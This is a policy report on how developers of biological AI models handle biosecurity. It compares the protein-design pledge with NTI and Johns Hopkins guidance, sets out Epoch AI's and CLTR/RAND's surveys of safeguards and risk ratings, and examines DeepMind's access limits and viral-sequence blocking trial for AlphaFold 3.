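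The signatories promised to help with outbreaks, report on their colleagues and choose their DNA suppliers carefully. None of these is among the main requests that NTI and Johns Hopkins make of model developers. The pledge, in turn, omits computing thresholds, identity checks and any commitment to decide in advance which test results would be unacceptable.

As a result, a developer could keep the pledge while disregarding much of the guidance. Suppose a signatory trains a general protein model on all available sequences, including those of dangerous viruses. She evaluates the model, finds no meaningful risk and posts the weights publicly. If she evaluated it in good faith, she has kept her promises. But NTI would probably want her to check who was downloading the weights, even if NTI rated the model low-risk.

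Conversely, a company could do what biosecurity organizations ask of model developers by excluding viral data, verifying its users and commissioning an outside assessment, but then order DNA for its experiments from a supplier that doesn't screen. Any signatory who placed that order would have broken the pledge.

### Controlling DNA or controlling models

These differences come partly from different ideas about where to stop misuse. The signatories particularly emphasize DNA suppliers, because making a designed protein typically requires synthetic DNA. The Institute for Protein Design's website summary of the pledge gives two examples, the duties to report concerning research and to buy DNA from suppliers that screen.

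Suppliers in the consortium already compare orders with a list of known pathogens. But a protein designed from scratch may look unlike anything in nature, so comparison alone might not be enough. Baker and Church therefore proposed that suppliers record every sequence they make, encrypted where necessary to protect trade secrets. Investigators could search the records only in an emergency and under rules agreed beforehand.

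If a new biological threat appeared, investigators could then trace its DNA back to its source. Baker and Church considered it very unlikely that anyone could create a dangerous agent on the first attempt, so they expected tracing to catch threats early. They also thought that knowing about the records might deter people from trying.

This approach leaves AI research largely alone. When LeCun signed as a supporter, he said in a post quoted by DailyAI that he wanted governments to regulate the machines that synthesize proteins, "not the AI research itself". Unlike a promise by developers, screening also applies to designs from any model, including models whose developers never signed the pledge.

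Biosecurity organizations support screening too. Christine Wormuth of NTI argues that many responsible companies already screen their orders, but that the law should require it because voluntary measures leave dangerous gaps. Advisers disagree with some protein designers about whether screening is enough. In *AI and biosecurity*, an August 2024 article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues noted that no country then required screening by law. A new US directive covered recipients of federal funding but not the private sector. They argued that even a universal requirement would miss some malicious orders, so someone should also review the most advanced models before release.

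Outsiders focus on models mainly because screening of DNA orders can fail, and a model that lacks a dangerous ability still gives an attacker less help when it does. A developer can influence what its model can do but cannot control every company that sells DNA. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on identifying the dangerous models beforehand.

Support for mandatory screening has since grown. In June 2026, scientists, technology executives and former officials published an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the trade magazine GEN reprinted. They asked US lawmakers to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for the machines that make it, and to require suppliers to keep records. The signers included Baker and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach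 amateur virologists*.

The letter's recordkeeping proposal resembles the one Baker and Church made in 2024. It is also compatible with the pledge, whose drafters listed support for mandatory screening as one way to carry out the third commitment. The letter contains no proposal to restrict AI models, so people who disagree about how to govern them could all sign it.

### "Necessary but insufficient"

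The *Science* article also criticized the pledge more directly. Bloomfield and colleagues called it a "crucial first step" but argued that voluntary commitments were "necessary but insufficient". Two of them, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had signed the pledge as supporters, and three others had helped write the paper that introduced Evo.

They doubted that developers could assess their own models reliably, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, many developers know little about biosecurity, and there is no standard method of assessment. They added that nobody relies on scientists' voluntary agreements alone to protect people in medical experiments or to ensure that laboratories handle live Ebola virus safely.

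This criticism applies especially to the fifth commitment. The person who decides whether a risk is "meaningful" would often benefit from releasing the model. Even a conscientious developer may underestimate the risk, and the pledge does not require anyone else to check.

Bloomfield and colleagues wanted Congress to let a federal agency require an independent evaluation before a model's release and impose safety measures if necessary. The rules would apply to companies and universities, but only to a narrow class of models. A model would qualify if its developer trained it on very large amounts of biological data with, for example, more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It would also qualify with less computing if the developer used especially sensitive data not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread.

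The first of these conditions would have exempted even the largest version of ESM3, which used about a hundredth of that computing power. In its advice to the AI Safety Institute, Johns Hopkins later suggested a threshold a thousand times lower. Experts had not agreed on a threshold, and the choice greatly affects which models a rule covers.

National laws would not reach every developer, but US law would cover many of the important ones. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had at least one author in the United States. Of the 20 models that used the most computing power, 18 had a US author. They urged other governments to adopt similar rules.

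The signatories had reasons to prefer self-governance. They wrote in their statement that the benefits of current protein design models far outweigh the potential for harm. Baker and Church warned that overly restrictive regulation could slow work on vaccines and other useful proteins. They also argued that protein design tools are highly specialized, which should make their risks easier to manage than those of AI in general. Haydon told GeekWire that rules suited to language models would not necessarily work in molecular biology.

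A pledge can also spread faster than legislation. This one gained signatories in many countries within weeks, while Baker and Church expected the regulation of AI to be "long and complicated". *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the pledge might reassure the public and help the field avoid burdensome rules. But it also said the commitments contained many general principles and relatively few concrete actions.

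The argument from expertise is only partly convincing. Protein designers know best what their models can do, but they may know much less about who might misuse them and what those people would need. That is a reason to bring in outside experts, which the pledge encourages but doesn't require. However, the law that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed would cover very few models, so most developers would still rely on their own judgement, with or without the pledge.

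### What happened after the signing

Signatories have since met on 9 and 10 January 2025, when scientists and policy specialists gathered in Washington for a reception and a Responsible Biodesign Workshop. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025), the workshop opened with a presentation of the pledge, and participants discussed how to put the commitments into practice. The seventh commitment calls for this kind of meeting, though a single workshop doesn't show that the meetings are regular.

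In June 2025, Rivera, Hanke and colleagues published *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, which lists actions recommended at the meeting. It calls for DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences, further assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools, and lasting forums where scientists and policy staff can work together. Haydon and several signatories were among the authors. The recommendations build on the pledge without replacing it, and there is no public record that the ten commitments have been revised. The version with signatures up to April 2025 is still dated 8 March 2024.

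No one appears to have published a check on whether signatories are keeping their promises. A survey of the Rosetta Commons community in late 2024 produced no examples of researchers assessing the AI models themselves for risk, although Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, caution that many respondents may have been users of the tools, not developers. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, collects developers' public statements on biosecurity. It is organized by tool, so anyone using it to check the pledge would first have to match each model to the people who signed.

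## How many biological AI models are released with safeguards?

Few developers of biological AI models report any safeguard. Epoch AI has surveyed the field twice, and each time it found safeguards for about 3% of the models. The second survey included frontier LLMs, which nearly always have safeguards. Among the other models in that survey, the share was 1.4%. But many biological models may not need safeguards, so these percentages don't measure how many developers have disregarded the guidance.

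### The 2025 count

Villalobos and Atanasov (2025), in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage*, reported that fewer than 3% of the more than 360 models in Epoch AI's biology dataset had any safeguard, or about ten models at most. They counted filtering of training data, risk evaluations, refusal of harmful requests and access controls as safeguards.

Villalobos and Atanasov prioritized recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. They noticed that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. A dataset weighted towards such models would, if anything, make safeguards look more common than they were across the field.

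### How Epoch AI carried out its 2026 survey

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a larger survey of 1,196 models released since about September 2024. It covers tools for designing proteins, drugs, genomes, vaccines and the modified viruses used in gene therapy. It also covers tools that predict the properties of pathogens, general-purpose biology models, and AI agents that help with biological research. Protein engineering and small-molecule design account for nearly half of the entries. Sentinel Bio, a charitable fund that works to prevent pandemics, paid for both surveys.

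The team searched two databases of academic papers and a chemistry preprint server and found about 34,000 candidates. It used a small language model, GPT-5-mini, to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that described a relevant model. The team kept papers labelled "maybe" because missing a relevant paper would be worse than reading an extra one. It then used AI again to screen the full texts. The team could not retrieve 643 papers automatically, so it downloaded 478 of them by hand and dropped the other 165, which it would have had to buy.

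Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then extracted the details of each model, including any safeguards. It had to support its answers with exact quotations from the paper. If a paper presented several official versions of a model, each got its own entry, so the survey counts models rather than developers or releases.

Human reviewers checked 72 "notable" models in full, chosen because they came from prominent groups, appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, or had many citations or users. They also checked every entry that reported a safeguard. For the remaining models, the survey relies on the AI's reading of the paper.

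#### What counted as a safeguard

Epoch AI told the extraction model to look for concrete actions. Safeguards included removing the genomes of dangerous pathogens from the training data for safety reasons, training a model to refuse hazardous requests, and blocking its hazardous outputs. Epoch AI did not count the deletion of duplicate or low-quality sequences, statements that the developers had considered removing data, or vague claims to have "implemented safety measures."

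Epoch AI applied similarly strict rules to assessments and evaluations, and did not count ordinary accuracy benchmarks. If a paper acknowledged that a model could be misused but argued that the benefits of open release were greater, it treated this as a justification and recorded no safeguard.

Under these rules, the survey could record a team that thought carefully about misuse as having done nothing, if its paper gave only the team's conclusion.

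### What the 2026 survey found

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models, risk assessments for 2.5% and risk evaluations for 2.3%. Frontier LLMs made up more than half of each group. 95% of frontier LLMs had safeguards, and developers now routinely assess and evaluate these models for biological risks before release.

Epoch AI published these results as percentages. The following table gives approximate counts reconstructed from those percentages and does not come from Epoch AI.

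| Measure | All models (1,196) | Frontier LLMs (about 22) | Other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any safeguard | 38 (3.2%) | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |
| Risk assessment | 30 (2.5%) | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Risk evaluation | 28 (2.3%) | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |

The total of 38 models with safeguards is 3.2% of 1,196. The reconstruction splits them into frontier LLMs and other models using Epoch AI's figures on types of safeguard. Among frontier LLMs with safeguards, 95% filter requests or outputs while the model is running and 62% restrict access, which fits 20 and 13 models out of 21. Among other models with safeguards, the shares for different measures are 6%, 35% and 65%, which fit 1, 6 and 11 out of 17, bringing the total to 38. If the 21 are 95% of the frontier LLMs, the database contains about 22 frontier LLMs.

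In the last two rows, frontier LLMs make up 60% of the 30 models with risk assessments and 68% of the 28 with evaluations. That leaves about 12 other models with an assessment and 9 with an evaluation. The two groups overlap, so we can't add the counts.

#### What the 17 biology models did

Developers excluded data from training for about six of the 17 biology models. Epoch AI gives Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 as examples. About 11 models had safety techniques applied after training, and one filtered requests or outputs while running. These counts add up to 18, so at least one model had more than one kind of safeguard.

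Techniques applied after training are the most common, which is a little surprising because teaching a model to refuse requests makes more sense for a system that takes instructions in plain English than for one that completes a string of DNA. But the survey's biology models include research agents, some of which are built on general-purpose LLMs. Google's AI Co-Scientist, for instance, is among the systems that Epoch AI singles out for their assessments and evaluations. Some of the 11 may therefore be agents rather than models of proteins or DNA. If so, fewer than 17 biological foundation models have safeguards, but the public data do not show how many.

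At most, roughly 13% of the general-purpose biology models in the database have safeguards. General-purpose models make up about 13% of the database, or some 155 entries, and about 133 remain after subtracting the frontier LLMs. The upper limit assumes that all 17 biology models with safeguards are among those 133. It is only a rough guide to foundation models, because Epoch AI's instructions were to classify a model that handles only proteins, for example, under protein engineering.

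Safeguards also seem to be more common among prominent biology models. Epoch AI reports safeguards for 25 of its 72 notable models (35%). If the notable list includes all the frontier LLMs, which seems likely, then about 4 of the other 50 notable models (8%) have safeguards. That would be several times the share for biology models generally, but the difference is uncertain because it depends on only four models.

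#### Has anything changed since 2025?

The results of the two surveys look almost identical, but safeguards could still have become more or less common among comparable models, because the surveys used different samples and definitions. The 2025 dataset favoured leading models, while the 2026 survey was meant to include obscure ones as well. Villalobos and Atanasov also counted risk evaluations as safeguards, whereas the later survey reports them separately.

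### The Global Risk Index

Epoch AI did not rate how dangerous each model was. The British think tank CLTR and the policy research institute RAND Europe rated the danger of a much smaller group of tools in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025.

The researchers began with a broad search. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by one of them, lists 1,131 tools: 890 from a literature search, 196 suggested by experts and 45 from a targeted search. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later paper that draws on the index, gives the total as 1,107. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it does not affect the ratings, because both sources agree on the number of tools assessed.

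The researchers picked out 367 tools from the full list that might have frontier capabilities. They then chose 57 of these to assess, trying to include a variety of tasks, technical designs and abilities relevant to misuse. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave each of 57 tools a composite score based on what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could obtain it. It rated 13 tools "Red", which indicates high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

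Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and 47 of all 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open component. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the researchers found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how accessible it was.

The lack of a correlation is probably more informative than the 61.5% figure. If developers were following advice to restrict riskier tools, we would expect more capable tools to be harder to obtain, at least when developers recognized the risk. The 61.5% figure is harder to interpret because it describes only 13 tools, so reclassifying one would change it by nearly eight percentage points. The researchers also considered availability when scoring the tools. If being easy to obtain raised a tool's score, open tools were more likely to be rated Red.

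The researchers meant the index to help choose tools for closer study, so a Red rating does not establish that a tool is dangerous. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools urgently. A "fully open" tool may still have safeguards, since its developers may have excluded data before training. The index does not establish whether developers followed the guidance, but the eight open Red tools are good candidates for investigating that question.

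Outsiders cannot take that closer look because the index does not name the 57 tools, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper written at a hackathon. They interpret the omission as a deliberate choice to avoid directing people to the most worrying tools.

### Which figure belongs to which survey?

Writers often cite the two projects together, and their figures are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly attributes them to separate studies, citing the index for findings on the highest-performing tools and another study for the finding that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The second finding appears to come from Epoch AI's 2025 dataset, which has nearly the same size and result.

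*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post about that report, presents the same figures together without saying that they come from different studies. The 3% is the share of models with safeguards in a broad collection, most of which nobody had rated for risk. A reader of the post could easily conclude instead that 97% of the tools researchers had identified as dangerous had no safeguards.

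| Figure | Source | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3% had a safeguard | Villalobos and Atanasov | Over 360 biological models, with priority to leading ones |
| 3.2% had a safeguard | Epoch AI, 2026 survey | 1,196 models, including frontier LLMs |
| 1.4% had a safeguard | Epoch AI, 2026 survey | About 1,174 models, excluding frontier LLMs |
| 23% had open weights | Epoch AI, 2026 survey | 1,196 models |
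| 23% were rated Red | Global Risk Index | 57 state-of-the-art tools |
| 61.5% were fully open | Global Risk Index | The 13 tools rated Red |

The two 23% figures are unrelated. The blog post also says that most biological AI tools already have open weights, but Epoch AI's survey, published two months later, found open weights for fewer than a quarter of models. Developers shared the code needed to run a model more often, for 58% of models, and 46% of models had open training data.

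We also can't apply the index's 23% to biological tools in general. The researchers chose frontier tools to score, so the share of Red tools among the thousand or so they didn't score is probably lower. The 13 Red tools make up about 1% of the full list, so the true share is at least that high, but nobody has established what it is.

### What the surveys could have missed

The 2026 survey probably undercounts safeguards. People checked every reported safeguard, so few of the 38 are likely to be mistakes. But outside the notable models, nobody systematically checked the entries marked as having none, so any safeguard the AI missed there would not have been counted. Epoch AI does not say how often this happened.

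The share of biology models with safeguards would still be low even if the AI had a high error rate. If the AI had missed as many models with safeguards as it found, the true number would be 34, or 2.9%. For the share to reach 10%, it would have had to miss about 100 of them.

A more serious gap is that the extraction relied on papers, so it could miss user checks described on a download page, restrictions in a licence or a risk assessment in a blog post. Epoch AI also says it has limited insight into models that biotech and pharmaceutical companies develop for their own use. Keeping a model in-house restricts access very tightly, but the survey won't include the model if the company never publishes a paper about it.

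Access restrictions may be especially easy to miss. Epoch AI includes them in its general definition of a safeguard, but the instructions it published for the extraction model list only data curation, evaluations, risk assessments and techniques applied after training. Epoch AI reports access restrictions for frontier LLMs, so it must have recorded them some other way, but it is unclear whether it did so consistently for biology models.

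The survey also lists 3.8% of models, or about 45, as available only through an API. This is more than the number of models with safeguards, so at least seven API-only models were not counted as having one. Excluding them may be right, since a company can use an API just to charge for its product, but the count then omits the control that an API still gives the developer.

About a fifth of the entries raise a similar problem because they adapt an existing model, most often the protein model ESM-2. If the original model's developer left dangerous data out of training, that exclusion might still limit what the adapted model can do, but the paper describing the adapted model may not mention it.

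Outsiders can't easily correct these errors because Epoch AI removes the safeguard information from its public database, though researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. Villalobos and Atanasov withheld the same kind of details in 2025 to protect sensitive information about how the safeguards work. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means a developer can't look up its own entry and point out a mistake.

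### Why a low share is not a rate of non-compliance

NTI lists the figure of less than 3% on its home page among its statistics on biological threats. But a developer who openly posts a tool at NTI's lowest risk level is following NTI's framework, even though the tool counts towards the 97% of models without safeguards.

Other advisers, including Johns Hopkins, also focus on a minority of tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that biological tools differ in risk, and it largely sets aside many that serve defensive or analytical purposes, such as quality control. Even if all developers followed the guidance, they would still release most models without restrictions.

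Whether 17 biology models with safeguards is a low number therefore depends on how many models needed them. If one in 50 of the 1,174 models did, or about 23, the 17 could include most of the models that needed safeguards. If one in five did, or about 235, at most 7% of those models had them. We can't tell from the surveys which scenario is closer to the truth, or whether the 17 models were the ones that most needed safeguards.

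This argument is a weaker defence for skipping risk assessment, because a developer can't know that a tool needs no restriction without thinking about its risks. Only about 12 biology models had a documented assessment. However, NTI does not ask developers to publish their risk ratings, and a short internal discussion might be enough for a plainly harmless tool. Johns Hopkins asks for an assessment or evaluation of only some models. So we can't infer from this low number how many developers didn't follow the guidance.

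#### What a compliance rate would need

To calculate the compliance rate for a recommendation, a researcher would count the models it applied to when they were released, then find the share whose developers followed it. The number of models counted would differ for each recommendation, because a model might need an assessment but turn out not to need restricted access.

A researcher would struggle to check which models meet the conditions that Johns Hopkins proposed for assessing a model. Epoch AI could estimate the computing used for only a small share of the models in its database, so the researcher could not check most of them against the computing threshold. Epoch AI also found that 38 of the 1,009 models with information on training data had used one database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, but without an official list of sensitive data, nobody can say how many of those 38 used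 highly sensitive data. The researcher would also have to search each paper for claims that the model had a capability of concern.

Someone other than the developer would also have to rate the risk, because developers could otherwise comply fully by rating their own models safe. The researcher would then need to check licences, download pages and registration forms as well as the papers, and ask developers about measures they had not made public. The researcher would also have to leave out models released before a recommendation appeared, or count them separately. For NTI's risk levels, that means every model released before January 2026, which includes most of the period the Epoch AI survey covers.

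Much of the information needed to compare models' risks with their safeguards may already exist. CLTR and RAND Europe have published an index with risk ratings for 57 tools, and Epoch AI has safeguard data on well over a thousand models. Epoch AI adapted its categories from the index and received search terms from the index's researchers. But the public can't match the ratings to the safeguards, because CLTR and RAND Europe withhold the names of the tools and Epoch AI withholds its safeguard data.

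RAND is developing a Risk Index Observatory, which could rate many more tools than its original index. The project's page, dated June 2026, describes the original index as valuable but mostly static. RAND plans to search the web automatically for new tools, use a language model to sort them by likely risk, and send the most important ones to experts. It also plans a calculator that will estimate a tool's risk from details its developer enters and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

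The page describes these plans but gives no ratings beyond those in the original index. The public website will carry only summaries, and only trusted government users will see the detailed assessments. Governments that also obtained Epoch AI's safeguard data might then be able to calculate a compliance rate, but other researchers would still have to examine models one at a time.

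## What did Google DeepMind do for AlphaFold 3?

Google DeepMind assessed the risk of misuse before it released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and published a summary of its reasoning. It judged the model safe to release, but withheld the code and weights for six months and still decides who may have the weights. It gave a commercial reason for limiting access. The only limit that was explicitly a biosecurity measure was a trial in which the public server refuses a small number of viral protein sequences.

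### The assessment before release

On 8 May 2024, the day DeepMind announced the model, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues) explained how the company had reached its decision. The paper defines biosecurity broadly, to include protection from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so it counts AlphaFold's contributions to medicine as biosecurity benefits. For example, a team at Oxford used an earlier version to help determine the full structure of a malaria parasite protein that is a promising vaccine candidate, then showed where antibodies that block transmission attach to it.

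DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team worked with AlphaFold 3's developers and outside experts on an "Ethics and Safety Assessment". They considered the likelihood and potential impact of each risk and benefit. The company's Responsibility & Safety Council then reviewed the assessment and gave feedback on the release. DeepMind also compared the model with existing resources, such as the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that already contained protein structures from viruses and other pathogens.

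Griffin and colleagues concluded that releasing AlphaFold 3 would not materially increase risk compared with other leading structure predictors that were readily available. Part of their argument was that AlphaFold 3 only predicts structures, whereas specialists mostly worried that language models would give people harmful information or that design models would help them create more dangerous pathogens and toxins.

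The distinction between prediction and design is not firm, because a prediction model can be modified for design. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to the journal *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues note that researchers had modified AlphaFold 2's open code for use in protein design. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold helped protein design advance, but their conclusion covers only the tool itself, not what others might build from it. This mattered more once DeepMind began sharing AlphaFold 3's weights than in May 2024, when nobody outside the two companies could modify the model.

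The comparison with existing tools has a weakness too. It counts only the risk that AlphaFold 3 adds, and the tools already available presumably included DeepMind's own AlphaFold 2. A company could pass this test with every release while the capabilities available to everyone kept growing. There is still a good case for the test, because withholding a tool does little if people can get an equivalent elsewhere. But Google presented AlphaFold 3 as a large improvement. It claimed 50% better accuracy than earlier methods at predicting how proteins bind small molecules, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Greater accuracy may not help an attacker much, but Griffin and colleagues do not explain why it wouldn't.

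Readers can't settle such questions themselves, because DeepMind described the process without publishing the assessment.

| Step | What DeepMind disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety assessment | Who carried it out, and that it covered the likelihood and impact of risks and benefits | The assessment itself, including the risks it identified and how serious they seemed |
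| Internal review | That the council reviewed the assessment and commented on the release | The comments, and whether they changed anything |
| Expert consultation | That it consulted more than 50 people, in fields from DNA synthesis to virology and national security | Their names and advice, and any disagreements |
| Comparison with existing resources | That it considered the Protein Data Bank and other AI biology tools | Which tools it compared, and the results |

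The reported number of experts consulted may also include some who never considered AlphaFold 3. According to GEN, John Jumper, a senior author of the AlphaFold 3 paper, told the press that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and found that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risks. But Griffin and colleagues give the same number for consultations over the whole course of AlphaFold's development, and they date the company's work on biosecurity to 2020.

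DeepMind carried out a risk assessment, which few developers of biology models have documented doing. It did not report a risk evaluation or list data exclusion among its measures. It also did not name a level of risk that would have stopped the release, a step Pannu and colleagues later recommended. Griffin and colleagues cite reports by NTI and CLTR, so they knew of the early guidance, but this doesn't show that the guidance changed their decision.

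### The server and the blocking trial

At launch, outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a free website, AlphaFold Server. Anyone with a Google account can register, but only for non-commercial work. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server* gives the maximum job size as 5,000 tokens, where a token is one amino acid, one nucleotide or one atom of a small molecule.

Users of the server have to pick small molecules from a fixed list, so they can't find out how a protein would bind a newly invented drug. They could run ten jobs a day at launch, and the limit later rose to 20 and then 30. Under the server's terms, users may not feed the results into software that screens for molecules likely to bind a protein, or use them to train a similar model.

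The server also screens requests for a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues wanted to learn how screening might work for more powerful future models, because nobody had yet settled how to check requests to a biological AI tool. They did not present the screening as a response to a danger from AlphaFold 3, which they had already judged safe. DeepMind kept the trial narrow to avoid obstructing useful research, invited feedback, and said it hoped to share what it learned.

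The block was still in place in 2026. EMBL-EBI's *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server* gives high similarity to sequences on a restricted list of viral pathogens as one reason a job might fail. Fewer than 0.1% of jobs fail for any reason, which suggests that the block causes little inconvenience overall, although it could mainly affect virologists who study those pathogens.

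DeepMind does not appear to have published any results from the trial. Other developers would want to know how many requests the server refused, how many of those came from legitimate researchers, and how DeepMind chose the list. Without that information, the trial has done little to inform later systems, which was its stated purpose. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, the company had dissolved the AlphaFold team by August 2026, although the server remained available. That may have made it harder to get an account of the trial from the people who ran it.

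### The dispute over openness

DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2 with open code, and many structural biologists expected the same for AlphaFold 3. *Nature* published the new paper with only pseudocode, a description of the program's steps that a computer can't run.

Wankowicz and nine colleagues wrote to *Nature* in protest. They argued that nobody could check the paper's claims with ten predictions a day, and that the fixed list of small molecules made it impossible to test one of the central claims, about drug-like molecules. They also argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that the result might not match the original. They were angry about the peer review too. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code, but never received it. He told GEN that the journal did not let him review the revised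 version either.

The letter does not discuss biosecurity. Its signers questioned whether a company should get the prestige of a scientific paper without letting other scientists reproduce the work. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford, called the published article "an advertisement".

Within days, after more than 500 people had endorsed the letter, leaders at DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs responded on X that they were working to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had over 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

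Google DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 in November 2024. Anyone could download it and use it non-commercially, but researchers had to ask for the weights. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3* described this as a middle path. By June 2026, Google DeepMind's code page, *AlphaFold 3*, listed the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but the weights were still available only on request.

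To obtain the weights, applicants fill in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* form with their name, country, institutional email address and the name of their non-commercial organization. They must also link to a website that confirms the organization exists. Universities, charities, research institutes, government bodies and journalists' organizations qualify. Google decides each case at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three business days. Approved applicants may share the weights only within their organization. Each file contains an identifier that connects it to the request, and Google records downloads so it can investigate breaches of the terms.

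These checks resemble those that Carter and Butchello proposed for low-risk tools fourteen months later. They may be stricter than NTI's framework requires, because the framework's example of a tool safe enough for anyone to download also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, though in much less detail than AlphaFold 3.

Unlike NTI's test, DeepMind's excludes some legitimate scientists because of who employs them. A biologist at an established drug company could easily prove that she was a legitimate scientist, but Google would still refuse her the weights.

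### Commercial or biosecurity reasons?

DeepMind said it set the limits because Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, told *Nature* that the company wanted to give scientists access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of a later *Nature* story, describes the server as a compromise between research access and commercial interests.

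*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that in deciding whether authors must share code, the journal also considers factors including "the potential implications for biosecurity and the ethical challenges this presents". This general description doesn't establish that biosecurity was decisive for AlphaFold 3, and in an editorial later that month *Nature* emphasized the need to work with private companies, which fund most research and often do not publish it.

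In *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, Johnson (2024), then a doctoral student in protein engineering, doubted that DeepMind had withheld AlphaFold 3's code for biosecurity reasons. He pointed to AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. In 2023, after consulting an outside biosafety expert, DeepMind published the code for AlphaMissense but withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Johnson argued that if DeepMind had the same worry about AlphaFold 3, it should have said so and released the code in the same way.

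Johnson found only a brief remark about expert consultation in the press release, but the longer biosecurity document supports his view. Griffin and colleagues do not argue that DeepMind needed to keep the code or weights private for safety.

The limits also fit the commercial explanation better. The server's fixed list of small molecules kept outside scientists from using it for the work that Isomorphic Labs hoped to profit from. The main terms on the weights form concern commercial use, training rival models and passing on the weights. And DeepMind promised academics the weights within days of a protest, which would have been odd if it had considered open weights dangerous.

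Safety could still have played some part in DeepMind's decision to restrict access to the weights, but the company has not published its internal discussions. Restrictions adopted for business reasons can also reduce misuse, since they let DeepMind see who has asked for the weights and trace a leaked copy. AlphaFold 3 therefore belongs in a survey of access controls, though the whole arrangement should not be counted as a response to biosecurity advice.

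### Open versions of AlphaFold 3

DeepMind controls AlphaFold 3's weights, but other groups have built models that do much the same thing. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University began reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the published pseudocode soon after the paper appeared, and that work became part of the OpenFold3 effort. According to CBIRT, a bioinformatics site, the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance and the start-ups Chai Discovery and Ligo Biosciences also developed their own versions. ByteDance calls its version Protenix.

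The best of these now roughly match or rival AlphaFold 3 on standard tests of how proteins bind small molecules, according to Buntz (2026) in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*. They are Boltz-2 (from MIT and the drug company Recursion), Chai-1, OpenFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

The safeguards on these models are less clear. Buntz and CBIRT compare them on accuracy and openness, but those comparisons do not show whether the developers of Boltz, Chai-1, Protenix or OpenFold3 assessed the potential for misuse or left any data out of training. Epoch AI's public data do not show which biology models have safeguards, so we cannot assume that these four have none.

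Whatever their developers did, the open versions make DeepMind's restrictions less effective at preventing misuse. Google can turn down a request for its weights, but the applicant may be able to use a similar model instead. Companies also use such tools, even though DeepMind refuses to share the original for commercial use. Benchling, which sells software to biology laboratories, runs Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on its own computers and promises customers that it doesn't send their sequences to outside software. Customers with valuable trade secrets have good reason to want this, but it also means the models' developers can't monitor requests.

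CBIRT says DeepMind's initial reluctance to share the code encouraged the alternatives. If so, the restriction may have led to more models outside DeepMind's control than an open release would have. But AlQuraishi's group had already built OpenFold, a trainable version of AlphaFold 2, even though AlphaFold 2 was open. He told GEN that an independent version of AlphaFold 3 would let scientists train new variants, including on private data. People would probably have reproduced AlphaFold 3 for that reason even if DeepMind had shared the code from the start.

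A restriction can still delay other developers. Rival developers needed months or longer to catch up with AlphaFold 3, and a delay like that could be useful if a model were dangerous and others were preparing defences. To stop a capability from spreading for longer, a developer would also have to withhold the description of its method or get other developers to agree to similar limits. DeepMind published its method in enough detail for others to begin rebuilding the model.

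The open versions also strengthen the argument Griffin and colleagues made in 2024 that releasing one more model adds little risk when several comparable ones are freely available. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others' models, and then nobody has to consider the combined effect of all the releases.

### AlphaGenome and the Isomorphic drug design engine

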